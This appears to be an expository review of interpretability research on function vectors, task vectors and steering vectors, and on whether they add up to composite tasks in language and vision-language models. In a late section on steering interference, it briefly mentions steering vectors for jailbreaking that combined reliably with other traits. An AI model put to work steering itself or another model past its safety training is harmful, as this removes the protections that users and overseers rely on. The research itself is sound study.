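In these derivations, the learning algorithm contributes very little. Its objective supplies a logarithm, or something close to one, which turns products into sums, and its limited number of dimensions filters out weak patterns. Neither has anything to do with analogies, and a standard routine for compressing tables does both without a neural network. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for a simpler objective, which makes each word's vector a multiple of the difference between the average vector of its neighbours and the average vector of random words. Any four words whose counts meet a certain condition get parallel offsets, whether or not they form an analogy.

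A learner can therefore acquire parallel offsets from regularities in text without looking for compositional structure. This weakens the argument that a parallelogram shows a network building *queen* out of royalty and femaleness. The parallelogram is still not an accident, but the attribute model's assumption that royalty and sex affect a word's context independently is a claim about composition in how people use words.

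The proofs cover word embeddings, which learn only from how often pairs of words occur together. A transformer also learns from word order and longer contexts. Karkada and colleagues altered the word counts behind their own embeddings but did not retrain Gemma 2 on altered text, so the evidence for Gemma 2 is only a match between predicted and observed shapes.

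## Inserting function vectors into a running language model

Researchers test whether a model uses the vectors in its hidden states by changing those vectors while the model runs. Many of these experiments concern in-context learning, in which a model reads, for example, "hot → cold, big → small, dark →" and answers "light". Todd and colleagues searched for the components that bring information about the task to the end of the prompt, and combined the components' outputs into a single vector.

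### From attention heads to a function vector

For each token, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens before it, forms a weighted sum of information from them and adds the result to the token's hidden state. The other parts of a transformer process each token separately, so information from the examples can reach the final arrow only through attention. Todd and colleagues therefore restricted their search to the attention heads. GPT-J has 448 heads, 16 in each of its 28 layers.

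The last token's hidden state after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + m_ℓ + a_(ℓ,1) + … + a_(ℓ,16)

where a_(ℓ,j) is the output of head j and m_ℓ is the output of the multilayer perceptron, a block that works on this token alone. Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of overwriting it, so it makes sense to sum head outputs from different layers. This addition is part of the transformer's design. It would take place even if the model represented each task as an indivisible whole.

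To find the relevant heads, Todd and colleagues used activation patching, which means copying an internal value from one run into another. They gave GPT-J 100 prompts for each task, with ten examples per prompt, and averaged the output of every head at the last token. They then shuffled the answers within other prompts, which produces sequences like "hot → small, big → young, old → cold, dark →". These no longer demonstrate the task. While GPT-J processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and calculated

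effect of the head = P(right answer, head replaced) − P(right answer, head unchanged)

For instance, if the probability of "light" rises from 0.10 to 0.14, the effect is 0.04. They repeated this for every head, using 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks, or about 200,000 patched runs in total.

The heads with the largest average effect were a small group in the early and middle layers. At the last token, these heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples. The function vector for a task is the sum of the top ten heads' average outputs on that task. Todd and colleagues used the same ten heads for every task, so the function vectors for antonyms and capitals differ only in those averages. They chose ten because accuracy levelled off at about that number for most tasks, and they used 20 to 100 heads in larger models.

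### Accuracy with and without the vector

The main test covered six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English–French translation, past tenses and plurals. Todd and colleagues added the function vector to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the model. The prompt contained either shuffled examples or no examples (zero-shot).

| Model | Shuffled, no vector | Shuffled, with vector | Zero-shot, no vector | Zero-shot, with vector |
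|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These models date from 2021 to 2023 and are much weaker than current ones. The percentages also count only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger. Including the other queries lowered GPT-J's accuracy only slightly on a few tasks.

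The zero-shot condition is harder because shuffled examples still show that the answers are, say, French words or capital cities. That is why the models score 32% to 52% on shuffled examples without an added vector. In GPT-J, adding the average of the whole hidden state instead of the ten heads' outputs gave 79.5% with shuffled examples but only 9.5% with no examples. The selected heads' outputs therefore have an effect that the rest of the hidden state dilutes.

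The averages combine tasks with very different results. In one set of zero-shot runs, GPT-J reached 83.2% on capitals but 19.7% on past tenses. Among the tasks outside the main six, the vector had little effect on synonyms, sentiment, lower-casing and naming an athlete's sport.

The vectors also work in prompts that look quite different from the originals. Across 20 other question-and-answer formats, GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy averaged 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without it. In the prompt "The word *x* can be understood as a synonym for", the antonym vector raised the share of continuations containing the antonym from 2.4% to 52.7%. The English–French vector sometimes made GPT-J continue in French after translating the word, although the examples used to create it contained only single words. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) applied the same procedure to models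 that take both images and text, and found that vectors for visual relations also work best in intermediate layers.

### Replacing the whole hidden state

Hendel and colleagues tested a stronger claim, that a model performs in-context learning in two separable stages. In the first stage, the early layers compress the examples S into a vector θ(S). In the second, the later layers apply that vector to the query x:

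output = f(x; θ(S))

This would mean that θ does not depend on the query and that the later layers do not need the examples. Neither is obvious, because attention gives every layer access to both the query and the examples.

They therefore obtained θ from a prompt that ended in a dummy query, such as *plum*, by taking the hidden state of the final arrow at a chosen layer. They then ran the model on a prompt containing only the real query and an arrow, and replaced the arrow's hidden state with θ. The later layers could still get the query from its own token, but they had no access to the examples.

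Hendel and colleagues tried this on 18 tasks in seven models, including GPT-J and three sizes of the first LLaMA. The procedure kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Without examples or θ, the models reached 10% to 20%. These results are not directly comparable with the 9.5% that Todd and colleagues got from whole hidden states in GPT-J, because Hendel and colleagues replaced the old state instead of adding to it, chose the best layer for each model and used different tasks.

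They also tested prompts whose examples showed a different task from the one θ encoded. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and θ encoded the *-ing* form, LLaMA gave the *-ing* form 95% of the time. When the examples showed the next letter of the alphabet and θ encoded capitalization, it gave the capital letter 77% of the time. So the later layers rely mainly on θ even when contradictory examples are available.

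All of these tasks have one-token answers. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the division into stages can be less clear in small transformers trained from scratch on synthetic problems. The in-context task vectors that emerged in these models were noisy unless the training procedure specifically encouraged them.

### Why a function vector is not a word offset

Todd and colleagues give three reasons to think that a function vector is not simply a word offset inside a transformer. Adding a word offset would move *France* to *Paris*, as in word2vec.

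Their first reason is that the antonym function vector works in both directions for pairs such as *up* and *down*. No single offset can lead from each word to the other, so the function vector cannot act as a fixed offset between word vectors.

Todd and colleagues found that accuracy falls sharply to near zero when they add the function vector in late layers, after about layer 48 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. A vector that simply moved one word to another should still work there, because the last hidden state determines the next word directly. Hidden states tend to grow longer with depth, which would also weaken a vector of fixed length, but that effect should be more gradual. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector activates non-linear computations in the middle layers. The drop is clearest on tasks that require the model to produce a new word. When the task was to pick an item out of a list,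 GPT-J's accuracy varied much less from layer to layer.

For the third, they looked at the words the vector promotes. A model's final step turns a hidden state into a probability for each word in its vocabulary. Researchers can apply this step to any vector of the same size, which is called the logit lens. It gives *Moscow*, *Bangkok* and *Paris* for the country–capital vector, and *cards* and *stocks* for the plural vector. Perhaps the vector works only by making such words more likely.

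To check, Todd and colleagues constructed new vectors that gave almost exactly the same probabilities to the original vector's top 100 words, and inserted those instead:

| Task in GPT-J, zero-shot | Function vector | Top 100 words matched | All words matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalisation | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capital cities | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
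| English–French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tenses | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

Matching the top 100 words recovers most of the accuracy only for capital cities, where the possible answers form a short list. On antonyms, accuracy drops to a tenth of the original. High accuracy in the last column does not show that the vector works by promoting words, because matching about 50,000 probabilities leaves a vector with 4,096 entries little room to differ from the original.

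*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a similar gap between what a vector does and what can be decoded from it in newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Nadaf expected the logit lens to fail whenever steering failed, but found that vectors can steer a model even when the lens does not reveal the answer. The paper's "function vectors" are differences between average activations, not sums of the outputs of selected heads.

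### A trigger for an unexplained computation

Successful insertion shows that the vector is sufficient to make the model perform the task without examples, but not that it is necessary, since the model might have other ways of recognising the task. Testing necessity requires removing the vector's contribution from a run with intact examples.

Insertion also does not explain how the model arrives at the answer. The country–capital vector is the same for every country, so the rest of the model has to supply each pairing, such as Japan with Tokyo. Todd and colleagues compare function vectors to references to functions in a computer program, which identify the procedure to run but do not contain it. Hendel and colleagues also state that they do not explain how a model forms or uses task vectors.

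A function vector that makes a model name a country's capital could combine a part for "country" with a part for "capital", or it could be an arbitrary label that later layers have learned to respond to. Inserting one vector at a time cannot distinguish these possibilities.

### Mappings that one vector cannot represent

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an in-context task vector acts like one representative example distilled from all the examples in the prompt. An earlier version, from 2025, specified that this example is a linear combination of the originals. If this is right, the vector should fail on tasks that no single example can convey.

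Their argument uses a simplified transformer with linear attention. From examples (x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_2) and so on, such a model predicts, for a query q, an answer proportional to

y_1(x_1·q) + y_2(x_2·q) + …

With one example, the answer is y_1 multiplied by a number, so it lies along the direction of y_1 whatever the query. The rank of a linear mapping is the number of independent directions in which its outputs can lie, so one example gives a mapping of rank one.

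Suppose the task is to switch the case of a letter, with *a* at (1,0) and *A* at (0,1). The model has to turn each into the other, which requires outputs in two directions and therefore a map of rank two. The examples "a → A" and "A → a" together produce the right answer to both queries. But if the model first adds them into one example, x and y both become (1,1), and the answer to either query is also (1,1). This answer points halfway between *a* and *A*, so it identifies the right letter but not its case.

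Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one mapping can swap two vectors only if they are equal or exactly opposite. They then tested this limit in Llama-7B by mixing each task with its inverse, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". The method was that of Hendel and colleagues, not the sum of heads:

| Task | Vector, forward | Vector, backward | Ten examples, mixed | Vector, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
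| Lower to upper case | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Verb to *-ing* form | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Singular to plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Present to past | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| English to French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

Changing case gives the clearest result. Llama-7B solves the mixed task perfectly from examples, but with the vector it gets the letter right and the case wrong about half the time. The last two rows are weaker evidence because the model also does badly with ten examples.

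Another possible explanation is that a hidden state taken after a lower-case query simply encodes "answer with a capital", which would also produce the wrong case for about half of all queries. Dong and colleagues found that inserting several different vectors, one at each arrow of a prompt with four examples, raised Llama-13B's accuracy on mixed tasks from 70.4% to 72.5%. The gain is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is small.

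Copying a letter and giving an antonym were the exceptions. With the vector, accuracy was 0.98 for copying and 0.73 for antonyms, compared with 1.00 and 0.83 from examples. Copying fits the case of equal vectors. Dong and colleagues assign antonyms to the case of opposite vectors, where multiplying either word's vector by −1 gives the other's. This qualifies Todd and colleagues' argument about antonyms, which rules out a fixed offset but does not rule out a very simple linear operation that maps each word to its opposite and back.

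### One concept in several formats

If a function vector represented the concept "antonym" itself, it should be similar however the prompt presents the task. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this in *Causality ≠ Invariance* with seven concepts, including antonyms, plurals, and cause and effect. They presented each concept through open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. They used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

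Function vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple choice. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for different concepts had a mean cosine of 0.90 when they came from the same type of question. The prompt's format therefore affects the vector much more than the concept does.

This is still compatible with additivity. Suppose that one concept contributes (1,0,0) and another (−1,0,0), while open-ended questions contribute (0,5,0) and multiple choice (0,0,5). The sums are:

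| | Open-ended | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | (1,5,0) | (1,0,5) |
| Concept 2 | (−1,5,0) | (−1,0,5) |

The cosine is 0.04 within a row and 0.92 within a column, close to the pattern that Opiełka and colleagues describe, yet the interaction term is exactly zero. Their cosines show that the vector depends on the format, but testing whether concept and format contribute independently would require measuring the interaction term.

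Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that respond to the concept regardless of format. They compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts and checked whether the outputs were more similar when the prompts shared a concept. They call the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector. These heads lie in similar layers to the function-vector heads, but the top 20 of each kind have only zero to four heads in common, depending on the model.

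They compared the two kinds of vector on prompts that gave some examples of one concept, followed by some of English–French translation. For the query *salty*, Llama 3.1 70B on its own favoured the French translation and gave the antonym *sweet* a probability of 2%. Adding an antonym vector had these effects, in percentage points:

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
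| Open-ended, English | *sweet* +56 | *sweet* +49 |
| Open-ended, French | *su* +31, *dou* +27 | *sweet* +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | *sweet* +35 |

*Su* and *dou* begin the French words *sucré* and *doux*, so the function vector from French prompts triggered a French antonym. The one from multiple-choice prompts mainly triggered the bracket that precedes an answer letter. This is a single query, but function vectors also had stronger effects across concepts and models when the formats matched, while concept vectors had more consistent effects when the formats differed.

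Concept vectors do almost nothing in a prompt without examples. They seem to amplify a concept that is already present, whereas function vectors can trigger the task without examples. Concept vectors therefore better fit the idea of an abstract, reusable component, but function vectors are what trigger the behaviour. Todd and colleagues tested their vectors in 20 layouts, all variants of open-ended question and answer, so the vectors' success there does not conflict with this result.

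### Choosing and combining the heads

A function vector also depends on how researchers select the heads. Patching each head separately is slow. *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (Pham, Segeler and colleagues, 2026) instead uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network to the components that contributed to it. This was faster and more accurate for vectors that represent instructions. Applying the vector in a distributed way also gave higher accuracy than simply aggregating it. The single sum is thus a convenient summary of what the heads do, but the model may not use the information in that form.

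A poor selection of attention heads can destroy the effect. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes a rule that ranks heads from a single run, after subtracting a baseline unrelated to the task. Without the subtraction, the rule still selected five or six of the same ten heads, but accuracy on capital cities fell to zero at every insertion strength. The other selected heads had large outputs for reasons unrelated to the task. An insertion may therefore fail because of the choice of heads, even if the model does represent the task.

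In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that each example in a prompt supplies a small task signal, and that the model's representation of the task is approximately the sum of these signals, with more weight on examples that make the task clear. Some of this follows from the design of attention, since a head's output is a weighted sum over tokens. The result concerns examples of a single task, so it is not direct evidence about whether the vectors for different tasks add up.

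In *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025) object to giving ten heads equal weight and ignoring the rest. They assign a weight to every head, add a separate weighted sum of head outputs at each layer, and adjust the weights by gradient descent until the model answers correctly. They report that this method outperforms function vectors on language tasks. It also works on numerical regression, where a small GPT-2-style model had to infer a mathematical function from examples and function vectors failed.

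The vectors that Saglam and colleagues learn are weaker evidence about the original model than those of Todd and colleagues. Todd and colleagues average the outputs that attention heads produce during ordinary in-context learning, and use the right answers only to rank the heads. Saglam and colleagues optimise the combination of head outputs to produce right answers, so it may work by mixing them in a way the model never does on its own.

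## Tests of whether function vectors add up to composite tasks

Todd and colleagues also tested whether they could compute the vector for a composite task from the vectors for simpler tasks. Their test has the same form as the *king* and *queen* analogy, with tasks in place of words. If the computed vector makes the model perform the composite task, that is some evidence that function vectors have separable parts and are not arbitrary labels.

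### The parallelogram of list tasks

Every task in the experiment starts from a list, such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". The tasks differ in which item the model should use and what it should do with that item:

| | Copy the item | Name its capital |
|---|---|---|
| First item | First-Copy: *Italy* | First-Capital: *Rome* |
| Last item | Last-Copy: *France* | Last-Capital: *Paris* |

Todd and colleagues extracted function vectors for three of the four tasks and used them to compute the fourth:

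Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

Suppose that each function vector is the sum of a constant m, a part for the position and a part for the operation. The right-hand side is then

(m + last + copy) + (m + first + capital) − (m + first + copy) = m + last + capital

Subtracting First-Copy removes the second m and the two unwanted parts, "first" and "copy". Without the subtraction, they would remain in the sum.

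They added the summed vector to the model's hidden state in prompts that contained a list but no examples. For comparison, they inserted a vector extracted directly from Last-Capital examples, and they also ran the model on prompts with ten examples and no added vector. They repeated this for seven other operations. The scores include every query, even those that the model gets wrong with ten examples. These are the results for GPT-J:

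| Operation on the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Summed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | .25 | .02 | .07 |
| Capitalise | .91 | .64 | .76 |
| Country to capital | .32 | .15 | .60 |
| English to French | .45 | .16 | .06 |
| Present to past | .89 | .18 | .29 |
| Singular to plural | .90 | .28 | .29 |
| Capitalise first letter | .75 | .76 | .95 |
| Product to company | .35 | .30 | .41 |

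The summed vector scored higher than the extracted one on seven of the eight tasks, though by only .01 on plurals. On capitals, first letters and companies, it also scored higher than a prompt with ten examples. It clearly failed on French and did poorly on antonyms, where it scored .07.

The results for two larger models were less one-sided:

| Operation on the last item | 13B: ten examples | 13B: extracted | 13B: summed | 70B: ten examples | 70B: extracted | 70B: summed |
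|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | .53 | .26 | .17 | .67 | .43 | .47 |
| Capitalise | .94 | .63 | .70 | .99 | .93 | .95 |
| Country to capital | .86 | .73 | .37 | .81 | .91 | .94 |
| English to French | .75 | .32 | .12 | .84 | .13 | .17 |
| Present to past | .96 | .22 | .24 | .98 | .93 | .94 |
| Singular to plural | .89 | .43 | .53 | .98 | .69 | .69 |
| Capitalise first letter | .85 | .89 | .89 | .67 | .60 | .68 |
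| Product to company | .47 | .44 | .60 | .49 | .34 | .34 |

In GPT-J, the summed vector beat the extracted one by the most on capital cities, but in Llama 2 13B it trailed by the most on the same task (.37 against .73). In Llama 2 70B, the summed vector equalled or beat the extracted one on every task, by at most .08. Both failed on French, which the 70B model can do well from examples, so the addition alone can't explain that failure.

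### What the accuracies imply about the vectors

The test scores the model's answers. It does not measure how far the summed vector is from the extracted one. That difference is

Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy − Last-Capital

which is the interaction term of the four function vectors with its sign reversed. If the four vectors were exactly additive, the summed and extracted vectors would be identical, and inserting either one would have the same effect. In GPT-J, however, the capital-city vectors scored .60 and .15, and the reported uncertainties are only .02 and .03. The most impressive success of vector arithmetic in this experiment is therefore also evidence that the four vectors do not form an exact parallelogram.

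Different vectors can trigger the same answer, so equal scores would not prove that the vectors are equal. The 70B results are still suggestive, because the two vectors succeed and fail on the same tasks, with scores from .13 to .95. Either the interaction terms are small in that model or the later layers are not very sensitive to them.

A summed vector can work better than one extracted from the composite task itself, possibly because GPT-J handles Last-Capital badly even with ten examples. Prompts for that task may therefore produce a weak task signal, while the simpler tasks produce clearer ones. Alternatively, the sum may be longer than the extracted vector and so have a stronger effect on the hidden state. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

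### The missing single-vector control

The obvious control is to insert only one of the vectors in the sum, as Linzen did when testing word analogies without the offset. Todd and colleagues do not report this for GPT-J or Llama 2. The First-Capital vector alone might make a model name capitals but have little influence on which country it picks. A random choice among the five countries in the list would then be right 20% of the time, and a preference for the most recent item would raise the score further. Without the control, we can't tell how much of GPT-J's score of .60 depends on adding the Last-Copy vector.

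None of the composition studies discussed below reports this control either. The closest experiment is in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), which adds two function vectors for the same task, one extracted from examples and one from written instructions. As a control, the researchers added the same vector twice. In some cases this worked as well as adding the two different vectors, or better, so a sum can improve performance just by making the intervention stronger. Doubling did this well less often when the prompt type differed from the vector's source, and the effect was weaker when the researchers chose the best layers for insertion. Both vectors represent one task, so the experiment does not test composition, but it shows why a composition study should control for strength.

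### Selecting a word and transforming it

Todd and colleagues suggest that their sums work because selecting a word from the context and transforming it are different parts of a language task. One mechanism might find the last country in the context while another converts a country to its capital. If each part of the summed vector triggers a different mechanism, the mechanisms can operate together without much interference.

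By the same reasoning, two transformations should be harder to combine, because they may rely on the same mechanism. All eight composite tasks pair a selection with a transformation, so they do not test this prediction.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*, did combine two transformations, such as finding an antonym and translating it into French. They trained their vectors instead of extracting them. For each task, they used ten word pairs and adjusted a vector until adding it to the attention heads' outputs in one layer of Llama 3 8B made the model give the right answers. They then added the vectors for two tasks and compared the sum with a vector trained directly on ten examples of the composite task. The scores are the proportion of answers that exactly matched the expected word:

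| Composite task | Sum of two trained vectors | Vector trained on the composite |
|---|---|---|
| French antonym | .324 | .551 |
| German antonym | .237 | .546 |
| French synonym | .644 | .768 |
| German synonym | .601 | .780 |

Nguyen and colleagues call the sums competitive. That is reasonable for synonyms, but for German antonyms the sum is less than half as accurate as the directly trained vector.

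The synonym results need particular caution because the French vector alone might account for much of the combined score. The synonym vector scored only .349 on English synonyms, but adding the French vector gave a score of .644 on translating a synonym into French, which looks like a harder task. A likely reason is that a word and its synonym often have the same translation. *Grand*, for example, can translate both *big* and *large*, so a model that only translates the original word will often be right without finding a synonym.

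This shortcut does not work for antonyms, because translation alone gives the wrong French word and the antonym task alone gives an English one. The sum's score of .324 on French antonyms is therefore better evidence of composition, even though it is lower. But Nguyen and colleagues, like Saglam and colleagues, optimised their vectors to produce right answers, which makes the vectors weaker evidence about the model's own task representations.

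A sum of vectors also cannot encode the order of operations. Adding one to 3 and then doubling gives 8, while doubling 3 and then adding one gives 7. The sum of an "add one" vector and a "double" vector is the same in either order, so it could reliably trigger at most one of these two composite tasks. The experiments on lists and translation avoid this problem because the capital of the last country is also the last of the capitals, and translating an antonym into French usually gives the antonym of the translation. A model could always apply the operations in one fixed order, but that order would come from the model's processing, not from the vector.

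### Sums of visual subtasks

Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026), in *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models*, tested composition in three models that process both images and text. A simple task concerned one attribute of the objects in an image, such as shape or colour, and a complex task combined two. In their examples, the model receives an image with "cube" for a simple task or "red cube" for a complex one, and answers yes or no.

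They gave each model three examples followed by a dummy query, and took the last token's hidden state. This is an in-context task vector, not a function vector, but they added it to another run's hidden state instead of replacing that state. They then compared the sum of two subtask vectors with the vector extracted from the complex task. Each task had 200 test questions, and they averaged the results over three random seeds.

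The images came from two datasets, CLEVR, which has computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and GQA, which has photographs. All three models did the same five CLEVR combinations and three GQA combinations. These are the average accuracies across tasks, calculated from the individual results:

| Model and dataset | Three examples | Vector of the complex task | Sum of subtask vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
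| IDEFICS-8B, CLEVR | .80 | .73 | .70 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, CLEVR | .69 | .42 | .20 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, CLEVR | .56 | .64 | .21 |
| IDEFICS-8B, GQA | .71 | .62 | .65 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, GQA | .68 | .61 | .65 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, GQA | .66 | .63 | .60 |

The summed vectors work for every model on photographs, but only for IDEFICS-8B on the generated CLEVR scenes. Qwen2-VL's sum for size and position scored .25, compared with .90 for the vector of the complex task. LLaVA scored .27 and .95. On LLaVA's three CLEVR tasks without position, the vector of the complex task scored only .10 to .12, so these tasks are not a fair test of addition. Shi and colleagues conclude that task vectors in these models are additively compositional, but the results in their appendix support a narrower claim.

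Adding vectors also worked for some combinations of three attributes in IDEFICS-8B. For colour, size and material, the sum scored .96, against .86 for the vector of the complex task. For shape, colour and position, the sum did much worse, scoring .52 against .77. Results could vary widely between seeds, even for pairs. IDEFICS-8B's sum for shape and colour scored .76 with a reported spread of .34, so small differences between the vectors' scores mean little.

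As a baseline, Shi and colleagues added randomly chosen subtask vectors. In IDEFICS-8B, these random sums averaged .39 across ten CLEVR combinations, compared with .67 for the correct sums. On GQA they averaged .26, compared with .65. The choice of vectors therefore matters. If each random GQA sum combined vectors for two of the dataset's three attributes, it included at least one correct vector, which suggests that combining one correct vector with a wrong one is not enough.

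How well a single correct vector would do by itself is a separate and important question. The query "red cube" already names both attributes, so a vector that just means "check whether the words fit the picture" might be enough. Guessing would also be right about half the time if "yes" and "no" were equally common answers.

### Why high cosines do not settle the matter

Shi and colleagues also measured the similarity between the summed and extracted vectors, which Todd and colleagues did not. In the layers they examined on CLEVR, the cosine similarity was .74 to .83 for IDEFICS-8B, compared with .62 to .71 for random sums. For Qwen2-VL, it was .85 to .90, compared with .76 to .80 for random sums. Qwen2-VL's sums are closer to the extracted vectors than IDEFICS-8B's by this measure, but only Qwen2-VL's sums fail when inserted.

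The high baselines indicate that the vectors share a large part, perhaps because all the prompts have the same format. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared part of length 3 and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. If the individual parts are unrelated, the sum of any two vectors still has a cosine of .92 with a third. A high cosine is therefore informative only to the extent that it exceeds the value for random sums.

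The shared part also affects the length of the sum. If one subtask vector is m + shape and another is m + colour, their sum is 2m + shape + colour, whereas an additive vector for the complex task would be m + shape + colour. Todd and colleagues avoid the extra m by subtracting a third vector, but Shi and colleagues do not. Cosine similarity does not depend on a vector's length, but a model's response to an inserted vector may, so the extra m could explain why Qwen2-VL's sums point in nearly the right direction and still fail. A simple check would be to insert the average of the two vectors instead of their sum.

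Shi and colleagues offer two further kinds of evidence. First, seven of the ten attention heads most affected by inserting the sum were also among the ten most affected by inserting the extracted vector. This is compatible with additivity, but the same heads might matter for any visual question, and the paper gives no figure for random sums. Second, a word such as *cube* has similar hidden states in simple and complex prompts, with a cosine of about .9, compared with about .3 for different words. But the same word would probably have similar hidden states even if the model's task representations were not additive.

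### Adding examples of one task

Wang and colleagues studied a different kind of sum. Instead of averaging over many prompts, they took the function vector of a single prompt and asked how each example in it contributes. To isolate one example's contribution, they restricted attention so that the last token could receive information only from that example and the query. They then fitted the equation

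v = w_1·v_1 + w_2·v_2 + … + w_n·v_n

where v is the function vector of the whole prompt, v_i is the vector obtained from example i alone and w_i is its weight. They fitted one weight per position across a whole batch of prompts, which is stricter than choosing new weights for every prompt.

The reconstructed vectors had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones and explained at least 87.5% of their variation on average. Most experiments used Gemma 2 2B, and others used larger Gemma 2 models and Llama 3. Inserting the reconstructed vector into a prompt without examples recovered most of the real vector's effect, at least 97% according to slides by Wang and colleagues.

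The weights depend on the other examples in the prompt. For instance, *put* → *put* could illustrate either the past tense or simple copying, while *buy* → *bought* rules out copying. In one test, three of ten examples were unambiguous. These three received 61% of the relevant heads' total attention in the intact model, but only 32% when Wang and colleagues prevented the examples from exchanging information. Further interventions showed that this redistribution of attention improved the function vector more consistently than did changes in the information the examples passed on.

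Since an example's contribution depends on its neighbours, this weighted sum is a looser structure than strict additivity.

More importantly, adding examples is different from combining tasks. All the examples in a country–capital prompt demonstrate one task. If each contributes a noisy copy of the same task vector, their weighted average will be close to that vector, whether or not the vector has parts of its own. Todd and colleagues' sum, by contrast, has to make the model name the capital of the last country, which none of its components does alone.

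The result therefore helps to explain how a prompt produces a function vector, but it provides little evidence about whether function vectors are composed of parts. Wang and colleagues limit their conclusion to how the vector forms, allow for non-linear interactions in later layers and leave compositional reasoning to future work. The prompts in which Dong and colleagues mixed a task with its inverse lie between the two cases. A single vector often failed on those prompts.

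### Interference between steering vectors

Research on steering vectors provides more evidence that vector addition can fail. A steering vector pushes a model's output towards a general trait, such as brevity or a casual tone. Researchers usually compute it by subtracting the average hidden state without the trait from the average hidden state with it. Combining traits differs from chaining operations, but both raise the question of whether two vectors keep their separate effects when added.

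*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that applying two steering vectors at once weakened the intended traits by at least 15% with every method tested. Many outputs were somewhat incoherent, and often one trait dominated the other. Scaling the vectors to equal length made the text more coherent but tended to make the imbalance worse. Only one method, adding vectors of equal length at a single layer, kept the text coherent in both models while weakening the traits moderately, but the two traits were still unequally strong.

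*ORBIT* (2026) gives two geometric reasons for such interference. Some steering vectors are much longer than others, so the longest dominates the sum, and which one is longest varies by layer. The vectors also overlap. At one layer, the cosine was −.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone, and .46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of −.45, their sum extends only .55 in the direction of each, so each trait gets about half the intended steering. With a cosine of .46, each gets 1.46 times the intended amount.

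This interference is compatible with additivity, because additive parts don't have to be at right angles. Even if a hidden state contained exactly additive contributions for "concise" and "expert", adding both steering vectors could still push less in each direction than adding one alone. A reply that is both brief and expert may also be difficult for a model to produce, whatever vectors are added.

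*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) describes earlier evidence on adding steering vectors as "mixed and under-characterized", but reports that vectors for language, conciseness and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training) combined reliably when each had the right layer and strength. However, *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* suggests that inserting vectors at different layers can amplify both traits and make the text incoherent. Because each vector has to be tuned, success shows that some settings produce both effects, but not that the model itself combines the attributes with those strengths.

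### Context-dependent changes and missing parts

*Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to testing geometry directly, by examining how a network's representation of a grid of coloured cells changes when the grid changes. The changes from moving a shape and from recolouring it combined accurately, provided that the researchers measured both from the same starting grid. Adding cells did not work as well. The sum of the changes from adding cells one at a time pointed in roughly the same direction as the change from adding them together, but it had the wrong length.

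The effect of adding a cell also depended strongly on which cells were already there. In one comparison with five other cells present, the change was nearly at right angles to the reference vector for that cell, with a mean cosine of only .044. This dependence was absent in the network's first block but appeared immediately afterward and persisted through the later layers. The same network can therefore represent some operations almost additively and others in a way that depends strongly on context.

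Composition can also fail because one of the parts has no good vector. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, extracted vectors for two tasks involved in understanding negation. In "I do not call customer service often", a model must first find the negating word, *not*, and then its scope, *call customer service often*. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten examples. Inserting the vector for finding the negating word restored about 90% of those answers in GPT-J and 80% in the newer Qwen3-4B, but inserting the vector for scope restored between none and half. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the models may not grasp scope well from examples, or that they may have difficulty extracting several words from a sentence.

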